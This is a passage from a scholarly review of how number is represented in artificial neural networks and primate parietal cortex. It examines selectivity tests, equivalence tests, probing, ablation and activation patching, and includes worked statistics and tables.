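or about 1 per cent. In a layer of 37,632 such units, about 369 would pass, far fewer than 3,601. (The three tests share a residual and so are not quite independent, and the many zeros in a network's responses also make the figure approximate.)

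This probability does not depend on the number of images, so a layer full of such units would still have a pass rate of about 1 per cent with 80 images per combination. Zhang and Wu found no units that passed. The units that dropped out were therefore unlikely to be noise. More probably, they had an effect of stimulus set, or an interaction, that the smaller experiment missed. Units that are silent for every image never pass, because their activity does not vary, so having many silent units would also lower a layer's pass rate.

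The table shows how quickly the test becomes stricter. The third column gives the probability of detecting a small effect of stimulus set that accounts for 1 per cent of the variation not due to number or the interaction. It assumes normally distributed responses.

| Images per combination | Total images | Chance of detecting the slight effect of set | Noise units expected to pass | Units that passed in the object-recognition network |
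|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 16% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | 60% | 1% | about 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | over 99% | 1% | none |

A unit with this slight bias would usually pass a test for indifference to stimulus set with 336 images, but would almost certainly fail with 3,840, even though its bias is the same. A non-significant result shows only that the experiment did not detect an effect of stimulus set, and a significant effect may be too small to matter.

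Applying a stricter significance threshold to all three tests would not help. It would remove false positives by making an effect of number harder to find, but more biased units would pass because an effect of set would also be harder to find.

Still, units can pass the test even when it uses many images. Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to report the number of items, using 9,600 images from the same three stimulus sets. The network reported the correct number for 95.6 per cent of new images, and 68.4 per cent of the units in its last convolutional layer passed the test. About 60 per cent still passed when the test used 100 images per combination. Training had apparently removed nearly all of the units' sensitivity to differences between the sets.

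The insensitivity did not extend far beyond the training images. When Zhang and Wu increased the variation in item size by half, the network's accuracy fell to 64.2 per cent. With 100 images per combination, no unit passed. Accuracy remained high for one, two and four items, and the researchers suggest that networks generalise better for small numbers.

On a function-based theory, these units may still represent number but misrepresent it when items are unusually large or small. On an informational theory, their dependence on size counts against the claim that they represent number. The variance test cannot show which description is correct.

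The unit counts also overstate the independent evidence. The 49 units in each map apply the same filter at different positions, so if one is number-selective, its neighbours may well be too. The 3,601 selective units could have come from as few as 74 filters.

### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked how selective the units were, and suggested reporting eta squared, the share of a unit's variation that is due to number:

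η² = variation due to number / total variation

This figure is especially informative in a network. Some of a neuron's residual variation is noise, but in a trained network's unit, all of it comes from differences between images with the same number and from the same set, such as the positions of the dots. A unit that responded only to number would have no residual variation and an η² of 1.

With 336 images, a unit can pass the variance test even if number accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in its response. The rest could come from the arrangement of the dots. Averaging the response over the 21 images of each number hides this other variation, as does averaging over all units with the same preferred number. Sorting units by where they peak before averaging them also guarantees a peak in the average, although it cannot by itself produce a gradual decline on either side.

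A unit with a large η² for number could also have a smaller but important dependence on size, so a researcher needs an equivalence test to show that any such dependence is negligible. The null hypothesis in an equivalence test is that the stimulus sets make a difference too large to ignore, whereas in the usual test it is that they make no difference. The unit passes the equivalence test only if the data rule out a difference that large.

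Suppose a unit's average response varies from 0 to 1 across the range of numbers, and the researcher decides beforehand that a difference of 0.1 between two sets would be too large. At the 5 per cent level, the unit passes if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. The results below assume an observed difference of 0.05 and a residual standard deviation of 0.4.

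| Images per combination | 90% confidence interval | Usual test for a difference | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.04 to 0.14 | not significant, so the unit passes | not passed, as the difference could exceed 0.1 |
| 80 | 0.02 to 0.08 | significant, so the unit fails | passed |

Testing with more images now helps a unit pass, instead of disqualifying it, if the stimulus sets barely affect its response. A noisy unit tested with few images fails, as it should, because there is too little evidence to tell whether the sets affect it.

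The researcher also has to set a limit for the interaction between number and stimulus set. A unit might respond more to the constant-area set at small numbers and less at large ones, so that the averages for the two sets are equal. The researcher can compare the sets separately at every number, or limit how far the preferred number may move between sets, say to less than half an item for a unit that prefers four. The second approach is useful because a larger shift could change the number output by a system that uses the unit.

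Neither method can detect that a unit is responding to a feature that varies with number in the same way in every stimulus set. Nasr and colleagues' sets did not vary contrast independently of number, so a Fourier unit would probably pass an equivalence test. With enough images, it might fail the usual test, because the relation between Fourier power and number differs slightly between sets. But similarly small differences could make a unit that followed number nearly perfectly fail too, so failing the usual test would not reliably distinguish the two.

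### Realistic images

The networks in the 2019 and 2020 experiments learned from photographs, but their tests for number used plain shapes. Because of this mismatch, a network might respond to the number of birds in a tree but fail the test with dots because it does not treat dots as objects. It might also respond to the number of dots only because dots are so simple.

Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024), in *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, tested trained and untrained networks on artificial but photorealistic scenes. In networks trained to recognise objects, the pattern of activity across many units carried information about number even when the objects and scenes changed. Untrained networks failed to discriminate number. Their activity seemed to follow summary properties of the image, so Chapalain and colleagues warn against using untrained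 networks as models of early number sense.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the work on untrained networks, in which random weights alone produce units that represent number. If they did, the number should have stayed readable when the objects changed. The result fits the simpler idea that random filters respond to the amount of contrast, which correlates well with number in dot displays but poorly in cluttered scenes.

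Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, used realistic objects for both training and testing. They trained networks based on the 2019 design to recognise objects, report number, or both. The training images contained 1 to 30 copies of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts, which shrank as their number rose to keep their total area constant. One test set used new images of this kind, another used objects that did not shrink, and a third used ten objects the networks had never seen.

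The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false answers. On new images like those used in training, the networks that learned both tasks scored 0.69 for number, and those that learned only number scored 0.64. Random guessing among the 16 numbers would score about 0.06. Scores fell for unfamiliar objects but remained well above chance.

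A network that had learned to judge number by object size alone would have done badly when objects no longer shrank as their number increased. Scores fell somewhat, but the drop was clear only for displays of two objects. Uncorrected Fourier power would also have been a poor guide, because the colours of the objects and the grey backgrounds varied at random, and so did the contrast between them. The networks must have used something more general, although it could still be a combination of visual features.

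Despite this performance, the last convolutional layer contained hardly any number-selective units. Brandes and colleagues tested the units on 16,000 images, 1,000 for each number, and counted a unit as number-selective only if its response showed an effect of number, no effect of test set, and no interaction between the two.

| What the network learned | Number-selective units | Share of the 37,632 units |
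|---|---|---|
| Objects and number | 71 | 0.19% |
| Number only | 19 | 0.05% |
| Objects only | 147 | 0.39% |

The network that could not report number had the most selective units. All three shares of selective units are below the roughly 1 per cent that would be classed as selective if the units responded only to noise.

Brandes and colleagues conclude that single units in the networks do not have specialised representations of number. Their evidence is weaker than the tiny shares of units that passed the test suggest. With 16,000 images, the test can detect very slight effects of the test set, and the sets contained different objects, so a unit whose response changed greatly with number could fail because it also changed very slightly with the shape of a bottle. An equivalence test or effect sizes would show whether the layer contained many such units or none.

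Their result shows that the share of units passing this test is a poor measure of whether a network can judge number, because ranking the three networks by that share alone would have put them in the wrong order.

The poor performance of the object-only network seems to contradict Chapalain and colleagues, who found that object training was enough. Brandes and colleagues suggest that their own task was harder because it required distinguishing 16 closely spaced numbers instead of six widely spaced ones. A network whose activity distinguishes 4 objects from 12 may still confuse 10 with 12. If so, the two results differ more over how precisely object-trained networks distinguish numbers than over whether object training produces any sensitivity to number.

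### Units and populations

A network can use number without any number-selective unit in the layer that supplies the information. Suppose one unit's response is proportional to the logarithm of total area and another's to the logarithm of item area. Both would fail the variance test. But for identical items,

log(total area) − log(item area) = log(number)

Two units in a layer can each appear to represent area even though the difference between their responses contains precise information about number. If one excites a later unit and the other inhibits it, the later unit can therefore follow number exactly. An experimenter who recorded only the two earlier units would report that their layer represents area.

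The same may happen in Brandes and colleagues' networks. Each network trained on number ends with 16 output units, one for each possible answer. The output for "four" should be highest when four objects are present, so it is a natural place to look for a unit that represents four. There are no selective units one stage earlier, so the final stage has to combine signals, as in the subtraction above. Units elsewhere in the network, including the output units, could still respond selectively to number.

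Other results also suggest that tuned units are unnecessary. *Learning exact enumeration and approximate estimation in deep neural network models* (2021) reports that a layer of monotonic units was enough for one type of network to classify numbers with the imprecision typical of people and animals. In *Reassessing Number-Detector Units in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Truong et al. (2024) kept only the units most relevant to behaviour and concluded that number-selective units were not critical to how the population represents number. Brandes and colleagues report that Chapalain's group predicted number in realistic scenes better when they left out the units identified as selective using dot displays.

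The structure of the object-recognition network is another reason to doubt that content should be attributed to single units. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each map over its 49 positions, and only the 768 averages reach the stage that names the object. Two images that produce the same averages get the same name, even if the activity is distributed differently within the maps. One unit's tuning can therefore affect the name only through the average it shares with the other 48 units in its map.

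This matters for any theory on which a representation's content depends on the consumer that uses it. Heemskerk's limit on what later stages can read out would exclude information that only a particular unit in a map carries. Under that limit, if anything in the object-recognition network represents number, it would have to be the average of a map or a pattern across several averages. Nasr and colleagues' matching network did read individual units, but they added it afterwards, and it is part of a different system with a different task.

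A population can also carry information that is irrelevant to its units' function. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* examines AlexNet's 1,000 output units, each of which represents an object category. The total activity of these units rose as the researchers increased the number of pictures in a mosaic from one to seven. Naming objects depends on which output is highest, so the total is a by-product unless a later system uses it to estimate number.

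The problem of correlated features is in one respect worse for populations than for single units. A single unit has one tuning curve, but a researcher can combine 768 averages in endlessly many ways. For almost any set of displays, some combination will follow number, another total area, and another contrast. Saying that a population represents number because a decoder can extract it therefore risks implying that the population also represents every other feature a decoder can extract.

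Two requirements can sensibly limit the choice of combination. Under an informational theory, a combination that tracks number in one set of displays should still track it, without refitting, when the objects, sizes and contrasts are new. Under a function-based theory, the combination should be the one that the rest of the network uses. These requirements may select different combinations. For example, a researcher might find a very reliable number signal that the network doesn't use, while the network's answers depend on a less reliable signal that fails for unusually large objects.

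Single units may still represent number in some networks. Thompson et al. (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, built a network with two pathways modelled on the primate visual system. It could count new kinds of object, and it developed units with number tuning like that of cells in the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. Whether single units represent number seems to depend on the architecture and the task. In a counting network, the output unit for "four" has a clear use of its own, whereas a single unit in a map that the network averages does not.

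A unit may also belong to several populations. Cho et al. (2026), in *Multiple Numerical Representations Within Single Units of Deep Neural Networks*, describe single units that carry more than one numerical quantity. If one later stage uses a unit to judge the number of dots and another uses it to judge the ratio of two colours, it would be a mistake to ask which of the two the unit represents. Its activity could contribute to both representations, as the letter T contributes to many words without having any of their meanings.

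### Language models and the choice of criterion

How researchers choose units also affects the kind of tuning they find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for number neurons in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. These models read numerals and number words, so the experiment concerns symbolic number rather than numerosity.

When the researchers ranked units by how well a straight line fitted their responses to number, the top units were all monotonic. A straight line is a poor fit for a curve that peaks in the middle, so tuned units never reached the top of the ranking. When the researchers instead fitted a quadratic curve and tested it on held-out data, they found hundreds or thousands of tuned units in every model. The mixture of tuned and monotonic units varied between model families.

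The researchers then compared each tuned unit's response to numerals such as 17 with its response to words such as "seventeen". In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the average correlation between the two tuning curves ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. Randomly chosen units had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, so much of the agreement was not specific to the tuned units. The tuned units' correlations are therefore much weaker evidence that they ignore format than they would seem without this comparison.

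Even with perfect agreement, these units would not be equivalent to the cross-format unit, because a model could learn from text that 17 and "seventeen" are interchangeable without being able to tell how many objects are in a picture.

### Size and spacing in vision-language models

Vision-language models accept both images and text, so researchers can simply ask them how many objects an image shows. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Numerosity VLM*, published a benchmark in August 2026 with the kind of controls that experiments on people and animals use. It contains 10,800 artificial images of apples, butterflies or human figures, in 12 numbers from 1 to 100. Three of its six conditions control size and spacing:

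- In the baseline condition, every object covers 2,500 pixels, so total area rises with number.
- In the size condition, the objects cover 250,000 pixels in total, so each becomes smaller as number rises.
- In the spacing condition, each object covers 2,500 pixels, but the outline around the group has a roughly constant perimeter, so density rises with number.

The other three conditions keep the positions and sizes of the baseline but remove texture, then shape, then colour.

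Fu and colleagues asked seven open models to choose the number of objects in an image from a list. Overall accuracy ranged from 15.6 to 84.0 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. The four stronger models were right for about 95 per cent of images with one to four objects, but for only 52 per cent of those with 20 to 100. All the models underestimated numbers above 50.

| Condition | Four stronger models | Three weaker models |
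|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77.8% | 20.2% |
| Constant total area | 79.1% | 32.2% |
| Constant outline | 77.7% | 20.9% |

If the models had relied on total area, holding it constant should have made them worse. Both groups did better, but the objects were also much larger. With 11 objects, the average object has about nine times as much area in the size condition as in the baseline, and the areas are equal only at 100 objects. The weaker models included two that shrink the 1,024-pixel image to a width of 224 or 336 pixels, which leaves a baseline object about 11 or 16 pixels across. These models may have done better only because larger objects are easier to detect at that resolution. A fairer comparison would use the same average object size in both conditions.

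The stronger models' improvement of 1.3 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.003 after correction), another example of a large set of images revealing a small effect. Fu and colleagues report a partial omega squared, an effect size similar to eta squared, of 0.325 for the choice of model and only 0.005 for the condition. This supports their claim that differences between the models mattered far more overall than the condition did. It does not show that every model was unaffected by size, since the weaker group's accuracy rose by 12 points in the size condition.

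A model can make equally many mistakes with spread-out and crowded objects while overestimating number when they are spread out and underestimating it when they are crowded. Equal accuracy therefore does not show that spacing has no effect on its estimates either. To detect this bias, researchers have to compare the direction and size of the errors at each number. They look at the interaction in a single unit's responses for the same reason.

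Fu and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict number from the activity of each layer in the benchmarked models. The classifiers succeeded from early in the visual part of the model. The stronger and weaker models differed mainly in the later, language part, where the weaker ones lost the number information before giving an answer. The researchers suggest that the weaker models fail more at turning a visual signal into a number word than at detecting the objects.

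The early signal may reflect the total area of the dots rather than their number. Fu and colleagues trained these classifiers on the images of coloured dots, where each dot covers 2,500 pixels, the same as each baseline object, so total area is proportional to number. The classifiers also received the average activity across patches of the image. In the earliest layers, this average could easily reflect how much of the white background the dots cover, which would be enough to predict number.

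Testing the same classifiers on images with constant total area would help separate these possibilities. Classifiers that rely on area should give much the same answer for every number. If the classifiers still predicted number correctly, area could not be the explanation, but another feature, such as total perimeter, could be. Even success on many such tests would not show that the model uses the signal when it answers. Fu and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and plan to intervene on the models' activity in future work.

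## Tests that remove or alter the signal

A classifier may be able to predict the number of dots from a layer's activity even if the rest of the network doesn't use that information. Suppose one unit's activity tracks number perfectly, but all its connections to the next layer have a weight of zero. A classifier using the layer's activity would predict the number correctly every time, yet removing the unit would not change the network's output.

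Interpretability researchers call such a classifier a probe. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) says it is not obvious what a successful probe shows. Researchers have taken success as a sign that the representation is good, that the information is readable or that it is easy to extract, and they often take failure as a sign that the information is absent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that informational theories of content explain why probes matter. On these theories, representing something means carrying information about it, so a probe measures nearly the right thing. If representation also requires the system to use the information, researchers have to alter the activity and see what changes.

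Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, mention three ways of interfering with a network. Ablation removes a unit or a direction of activity, patching replaces the activity from one input with activity recorded from another, and steering pushes the activity along a chosen direction. They also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that represents something, from its content, which is what that state represents. If ablating a unit ruins a network's counting, the unit is probably part of a vehicle that the network uses to count, but we cannot tell from this result whether the content is number or total area.

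An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. Two units may carry the same signal, with a later unit responding to whichever is stronger. Removing only one of them would then have no effect, even though removing both would change the later unit's response.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023) combined probes with interventions in *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing*, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. She proposed three conditions for a network's activity to represent a property of its input during a task:

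- Information: the activity carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity can misrepresent the property.

Harding includes the third condition because she thinks representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. *Representation in large language models* rejects the condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. For example, a monkey whose cells correctly represent four may still choose wrongly because its attention lapses. The paper also objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a particular task, which makes them less general.

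The objection may be right if the aim is to decide whether a state represents anything at all. Deciding whether it represents number or area is different, because which responses count as errors depends on which of the two it represents. But requiring only that error be possible is not enough to decide this, since the area unit could make errors about number or about area.

### Erasing a feature

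A common way to test whether a network uses a feature is to erase it. The experimenter finds the directions in the network's activity from which a linear probe can read number, removes them, and checks whether the network does its task worse.

Erasing number from a layer's activity can fail to separate number from a correlated feature. Suppose only one unit in the layer varies with number, and it does so because it follows total area, which tends to rise with number in the experimenter's images. A probe can then estimate number from this unit. To erase number, the experimenter has to remove every linear correlation between the layer's activity and number. The only linear edit that does this here holds the unit's response constant, which erases area as well. If the network then performs worse, the experimenter may conclude that it was using number, but it would also perform worse if it had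 been using area.

Using images in which number and area are uncorrelated solves this problem, because the probe could not decode number from the area unit and the erasure would not change that unit. The experimenter would also have to remove the correlation between number and every other rival feature, so an erasure experiment needs control sets as much as a recording experiment does.

### Silencing parietal cortex

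Experimenters can inject an animal's brain with muscimol, which temporarily stops neurons from firing. DeWind, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, used it in VIP and LIP, parietal areas where earlier researchers had found tuned and monotonic responses to number. If these areas were even partly specialised for number, silencing them should impair judgments of number more than judgments of colour.

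Two monkeys did both tasks, with the trials mixed together. In the number task, they looked towards whichever of two arrays had more red dots. In the colour task, all the dots in an array had the same colour, and the monkeys chose the redder array. The researchers injected either muscimol or saline at three sites in one hemisphere before at least 2,300 trials. They ran 15 or 16 sessions per monkey for each area.

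Silencing VIP had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.62). It slowed the monkeys' responses to arrays on the opposite side of the visual field, which the silenced hemisphere mainly processes, but the slowing did not differ detectably between the number and colour tasks (p = 0.11). Silencing LIP slowed responses to arrays on that side and also made them less accurate, mainly in the second half of a session. In those late trials, accuracy fell slightly more on colour than on number. The monkeys were 5 percentage points more accurate on colour than on number after saline, but only 1 point more accurate after muscimol (p = 0.04). Response times in the main analysis gave weak evidence of the opposite pattern, with number trials slowing slightly more (p = 0.05).

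DeWind and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a different result, in which Sawamura, Shima and Tanji (2010) silenced parietal area 5 in monkeys that had learned to make a set number of movements.

| Region silenced | Number task | Control task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 5 | producing a number of movements | the same movements without the number requirement | only the number task suffered |
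| VIP | choosing the array with more red dots | choosing the redder array | both tasks slowed |
| LIP | choosing the array with more red dots | choosing the redder array | both tasks slowed and became less accurate |

The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* takes the area 5 result as evidence that number-selective neurons matter for behaviour, and the VIP and LIP results as a reason for caution. The results do not contradict each other, since the regions, tasks and controls all differ. The area 5 control shows that the monkeys could still move normally, but it does not rule out a problem with keeping track of a sequence, which need not involve number as such. Recordings from the superior parietal lobule, which contains area 5, raise a similar doubt. According to *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex*, an earlier study there trained monkeys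 on fixed sequences of five actions and gave no sensory cue for different numbers. A monkey can learn to stop after five movements without being able to judge how many dots it sees.

The colour control is stricter in one way, because both tasks required the monkey to compare two arrays and look at one of them. But the number task also depended partly on colour. The two arrays always had the same total number of dots, with the colour counts reversed, so an array of 11 red and 5 blue dots appeared with one of 5 red and 11 blue. The array with more red dots therefore had fewer blue dots and a larger proportion of red ones. On half the trials, the researchers made the total area of each colour equal. On the other half, the array with more red dots usually had more red surface too, so a monkey could do well on those trials by choosing the redder array.

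In the VIP experiment, the monkeys were right on 78 per cent of the trials with equal areas and 88 per cent of the others. Red area probably helped them, but they cannot have relied on it alone. Comparing the drug's effects on colour trials with its effects on only the equal-area number trials would separate the two tasks better. Even then, the monkeys could have been using the proportion of red dots instead of their number.

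DeWind and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacks a third task that the drug leaves intact. Without one, slower responses after VIP inactivation might mean only that the monkeys were slower to move their eyes. They also estimated that eight sessions, fewer than they ran, would have given at least 85 per cent power to detect their main findings. This estimate covered effects they had found, such as slowing on the opposite side, but not a difference between the tasks, whose absence supports their conclusion.

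Other parts of the brain may also have compensated. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* describes experiments on four monkeys that judged either the direction of moving dots or which of two targets appeared first. It reports compensation for the deficits on two time scales. The monkeys tested on number still had one working hemisphere, and their prefrontal cortex also contains number-selective cells. VIP or LIP could therefore contribute more under normal conditions than a small deficit suggests.

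Muscimol also does not target particular cells, and most of the VIP cells it silences are not number-selective. Even if number judgments had suffered more than colour judgments, we would not know which cells were responsible. The experiment counts against the idea that the brain uses VIP or LIP only for number, but a cell can represent number in one task and contribute to a different judgment in another.

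### Silencing selected units

An experimenter can silence individual units in an artificial network, as Nasr and Nieder did in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021). They showed displays of zero to four dots to an object-recognition network and identified 3,939 number-selective units, about a fifth of which responded most to an empty display. They then trained a classifier to report the number of dots from the selective units' activity. The classifier was right for 84.6 per cent of new images from trials that the network had answered correctly in a matching task.

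Silencing the units that preferred zero made the classifier worse at recognising empty displays, while silencing the same number of units with other preferences had no effect on this. Silencing all the units that preferred a given number of dots likewise made the classifier worse at recognising that number.

The control is less informative than it seems. An empty display makes the units that prefer zero respond strongly and the other selective units respond weakly. If silencing a unit means setting its output to zero, silencing the first group changes the classifier's input much more than silencing the second. We would expect the same result if the first group responded to the absence of area or contrast rather than the absence of dots.

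Nasr and Nieder also added the classifier after training, as in the 2019 matching test. To find out whether the original network depended on the units, they would have had to silence those units and test how well it still named objects.

### Separating number from proportion

Cho and colleagues found more number-selective units in an untrained network than in a trained one. They also examined how activity across a whole layer simultaneously represents the total number of dots in an image and the proportion that are white. Their images contained 1 to 30 dots, some white and some black. They compared 12 network designs before and after training on photographs.

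In ordinary tests, training AlexNet made little difference to accuracy. A classifier that used the activity of 256 number-selective units to choose the more numerous of two displays was right 84.5 per cent of the time before AlexNet was trained and 85.4 per cent afterwards. The units themselves changed more, with their selectivity index rising from 0.569 to 0.948. Training made a larger difference in EfficientNet-B0, where the accuracy of classifiers that used a whole layer rose from 58.9 to 96.0 per cent.

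In a harder test, a classifier had to choose the display with the larger proportion of white dots. On conflict trials, that display had fewer white dots, such as four out of six against five out of ten. The untrained AlexNet scored 49.9 per cent on these trials, about chance, and the trained one scored 60.6 per cent. When count and proportion favoured the same display, the untrained network scored 76.9 per cent and the trained one 78.9 per cent. In all 12 network designs, the trained version did better than the untrained one on conflict trials. The trained networks' scores on those trials ranged from AlexNet's 60.6 per cent to 95.0 per cent.

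The untrained AlexNet's classifier did not follow the count of white dots alone, because it would then have been wrong on every conflict trial. Its score fits a mixture of count, proportion and noise. A high score on conflict trials does not by itself show that a classifier follows proportion. AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5 per cent on those trials but only 52.3 per cent when count and proportion agreed.

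To explain the improvement, Cho and colleagues measured how each quantity changed the activity. A layer's response to an image is a point in a space with one dimension per unit. They averaged the points for each number of dots and found the directions in which these averages differed most, which they call the number subspace. They found a proportion subspace in the same way. The angle between the subspaces is 0 degrees if they share a direction and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular.

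They then removed variation along the proportion subspace and measured how much worse a classifier became at reporting number. If x is the layer's response, μ its average response and V a set of perpendicular unit directions spanning the subspace, the altered response is

x − VVᵀ(x − μ)

This leaves the average response unchanged. Setting the activity to zero, by contrast, could harm a classifier simply by giving it unfamiliar inputs.

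A simplified case shows why the angle matters. Suppose number changes activity along one direction, proportion changes it along another at an angle θ, and the classifier reads number along the first. Removing the proportion direction leaves

1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

of the number signal. Training increased AlexNet's angle from 5.8 to 31.6 degrees, so this share would rise from 1 to 27 per cent. Real classifiers can lose less than this because they also read other directions.

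The angle increased in all 12 designs, though in one it rose only from 18.1 to 18.8 degrees. The table includes the five designs in which, before training, the classifiers estimated number better than a rule that always gave the same answer. Damage is the increase in average error, in dots, after removing the proportion subspace. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Network | Angle | Accuracy on conflict trials | Damage to number |
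|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5.8° → 31.6° | 49.9% → 60.6% | 3.22 → 1.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.4° → 24.9° | 49.9% → 82.4% | 6.38 → 1.17 |
| DenseNet121 | 2.4° → 11.7° | 55.0% → 78.8% | 7.70 → 2.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 17.8° → 20.6° | 61.9% → 95.0% | −0.92 → 1.28 |
| gMLP-S | 0.7° → 33.3° | 44.4% → 79.4% | 2.21 → 0.72 |

After training, reading number depended less on the proportion subspace in four of the five designs. The reverse test covered the ten designs that had usable classifiers for proportion before training. In six of them, including AlexNet, removing the number subspace impaired the reading of proportion more after training than before. The changes were small, but they do not fit a simple account in which training makes number and proportion independent of each other.

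As a control, Cho and colleagues also removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions, which tests whether removing any two directions would do as much harm. This control is lenient in a large layer. AlexNet's layer has 43,264 dimensions, so two random directions would contain on average about 0.005 per cent of the squared length of any signal. Removing almost any direction along which the activity varies strongly would do more harm than removing two random directions. A more demanding control would remove directions that follow dot size and account for as much variation as the proportion subspace.

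The researchers also altered the geometry directly by editing the recorded activity, without changing the images or the trained networks. They shifted the angle by up to 15 degrees either way. Widening the angle reduced the damage from ablation and narrowing it increased the damage, but newly fitted classifiers decoded both quantities about as accurately as before. Separately, they spread out the responses to each combination of number and proportion so that responses to different combinations overlapped more. This made the classifiers less accurate and increased the damage from ablation.

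They conclude that accurate decoding does not necessarily imply that the representations are functionally independent. This is sound for the classifiers they fitted, which can predict number equally well from two layers even though removing the proportion subspace ruins the predictions from one and barely affects those from the other. However, the effect of the angle is largely what we would expect from the geometry, and they did not pass the edited activity to later layers of any network. The experiment therefore does not show whether a network itself uses number and proportion independently.

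It also does little to distinguish number from area, because the number subspace contains whatever changes on average with the number of dots, which can include total area or Fourier power. Cho and colleagues fitted a number classifier to their original images, then tested it on images where total area rose with number, was balanced across numbers, or fell as number rose. The classifier predicted number more accurately from trained networks than from untrained ones in all three cases. The trained networks' advantage therefore did not depend on area rising with number, but the predictions could still have shifted somewhat with area.

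The separation can develop without category labels. AlexNet trained without labels on computer-generated patterns reached an angle of 58.3 degrees, larger than after ordinary training on photographs. When the researchers shuffled the photographs' labels, so that training taught the network nothing useful about objects, the angle fell to 1.8 degrees.

### Changing the signal and watching the choice

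Ablating a signal shows which abilities get worse without it. To learn how a system uses the signal, an experimenter can set the signal to the value it would normally have for a different display and see how the system's behaviour changes.

A network could be trained to choose the test display that matches a sample in both number and total area. The sample has six dots of 100 pixels each, or 600 pixels in all. The experimenter takes a group of units with various preferences and replaces their activity with what they produce for four such dots, or 400 pixels. The network then chooses among four test displays.

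| Test display | 600 pixels in all | 400 pixels in all |
|---|---|---|
| Six dots | the change had no effect on the choice | the network used the signal as area |
| Four dots | the network used the signal as number | the change affected both quantities |

Altering a group of area units should make the network choose six smaller dots, while altering a group of number units should make it choose four larger ones. The experimenter needs to alter a whole group because a single tuned unit's activity does not show whether the number has increased or decreased.

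This design works because the task requires the network to track number and area separately. If the task involved only number, the result could be misleading. For example, a network trained to report the number of identical 100-pixel dots might do so using units that respond only to total area. Setting those units to their usual activity for 400 pixels would make the network answer "four", which could be mistaken for evidence that the units represent number.

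The experimenter can identify the area units by taking the replacement activity from displays that differ from the sample in only one quantity. The table gives the network's answer for a sample of six dots covering 600 pixels.

| Source of the replacement activity | If the network relies on area units | If it relies on number units |
|---|---|---|
| Four dots covering 600 pixels | six | four |
| Six dots covering 400 pixels | four | six |

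If the units track area, the second replacement makes the network answer "four" even though both displays had six dots. This result would be strong evidence that the units track area and that the network uses them to report number. However, if the network was trained on identical dots, a function-based theory of content may not determine what the units represent.

The network may also give an answer between four and six. Activity outside the altered group still comes from the original sample, and the network may combine it with the replacement. An answer of "five" would suggest that the experimenter had changed only part of the signal. To check this, the experimenter could enlarge the altered group and see whether the answer then matched the replacement.

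This is much harder to do in a brain. Cells that prefer four can lie beside cells that prefer two, so current from an electrode would excite both and produce a pattern that no display normally causes. The experimenter would need to control many cells individually and know what each one prefers. Even with that control, the experimenter would need displays that separate number from area to tell which quantity the altered pattern stood for.

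The same design can separate the number of characters in a line from the number of tokens, the chunks of text a language model processes. Longer lines usually have more of both. Suppose a model is continuing a text whose lines are all 60 characters wide, and some of its activity changes steadily along each line. Replacing this activity with activity from later in a line might make the model start a new line too early, but that would happen whether the activity followed characters or tokens.

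Suppose the model has read 40 characters in 10 tokens. The experimenter could replace the signal with activity from another line, first from a point where the model has read 50 characters in 10 tokens, and then from a point where it has read 40 characters in 13 tokens. If the model uses the signal as a character count, only the first replacement should make it end the line early, by about ten characters. If it uses the signal as a token count, only the second replacement should make it end the line early.

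## Whether the quantity represented is number

Suppose a group of units tracks how many items there are. Experimenters have excluded every non-numerical feature they can think of, and have shown that an animal relies on these units when it chooses the larger of two sets. Philosophers still disagree about what quantity such a system represents, and the table lists the main candidates.

| Candidate | What the system would represent when four dots appear |
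|---|---|
| Cardinal number | that there are four |
| Comparative cardinality | that there are as many dots as members of some other set, or more, or fewer |
| Pure magnitude | an amount, with nothing to mark it as a number rather than a length or a duration |
| Ratio | how the dots compare with another quantity, such as two to one |
| Substitute for number | something like four, but too rough to be a number |

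Writers often call the substitute "numerosity", which is confusing because most experimenters use that word for the number of items itself.

Most of the debate is about the approximate number system, psychologists' name for whatever lets people and many other animals judge number without counting. Its accuracy in comparing two numbers depends on their ratio, a pattern called Weber's law. People find 8 and 10 easier to tell apart than 10 and 12, and 5 and 10 as easy to tell apart as 10 and 20. Clarke and Beck argue that this system represents numbers of the familiar kind in their 2021 article *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers*, which drew 26 commentaries.

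### Confounds and congruency

Gebuis and colleagues (2016) and Leibovich and colleagues (2017) argued that the system may represent only non-numerical features. They based one argument on people's errors, such as the tendency to overestimate the number of dots when the outline around them is large. Gebuis and colleagues asked what use a dedicated number system would be if irrelevant features could change its estimates.

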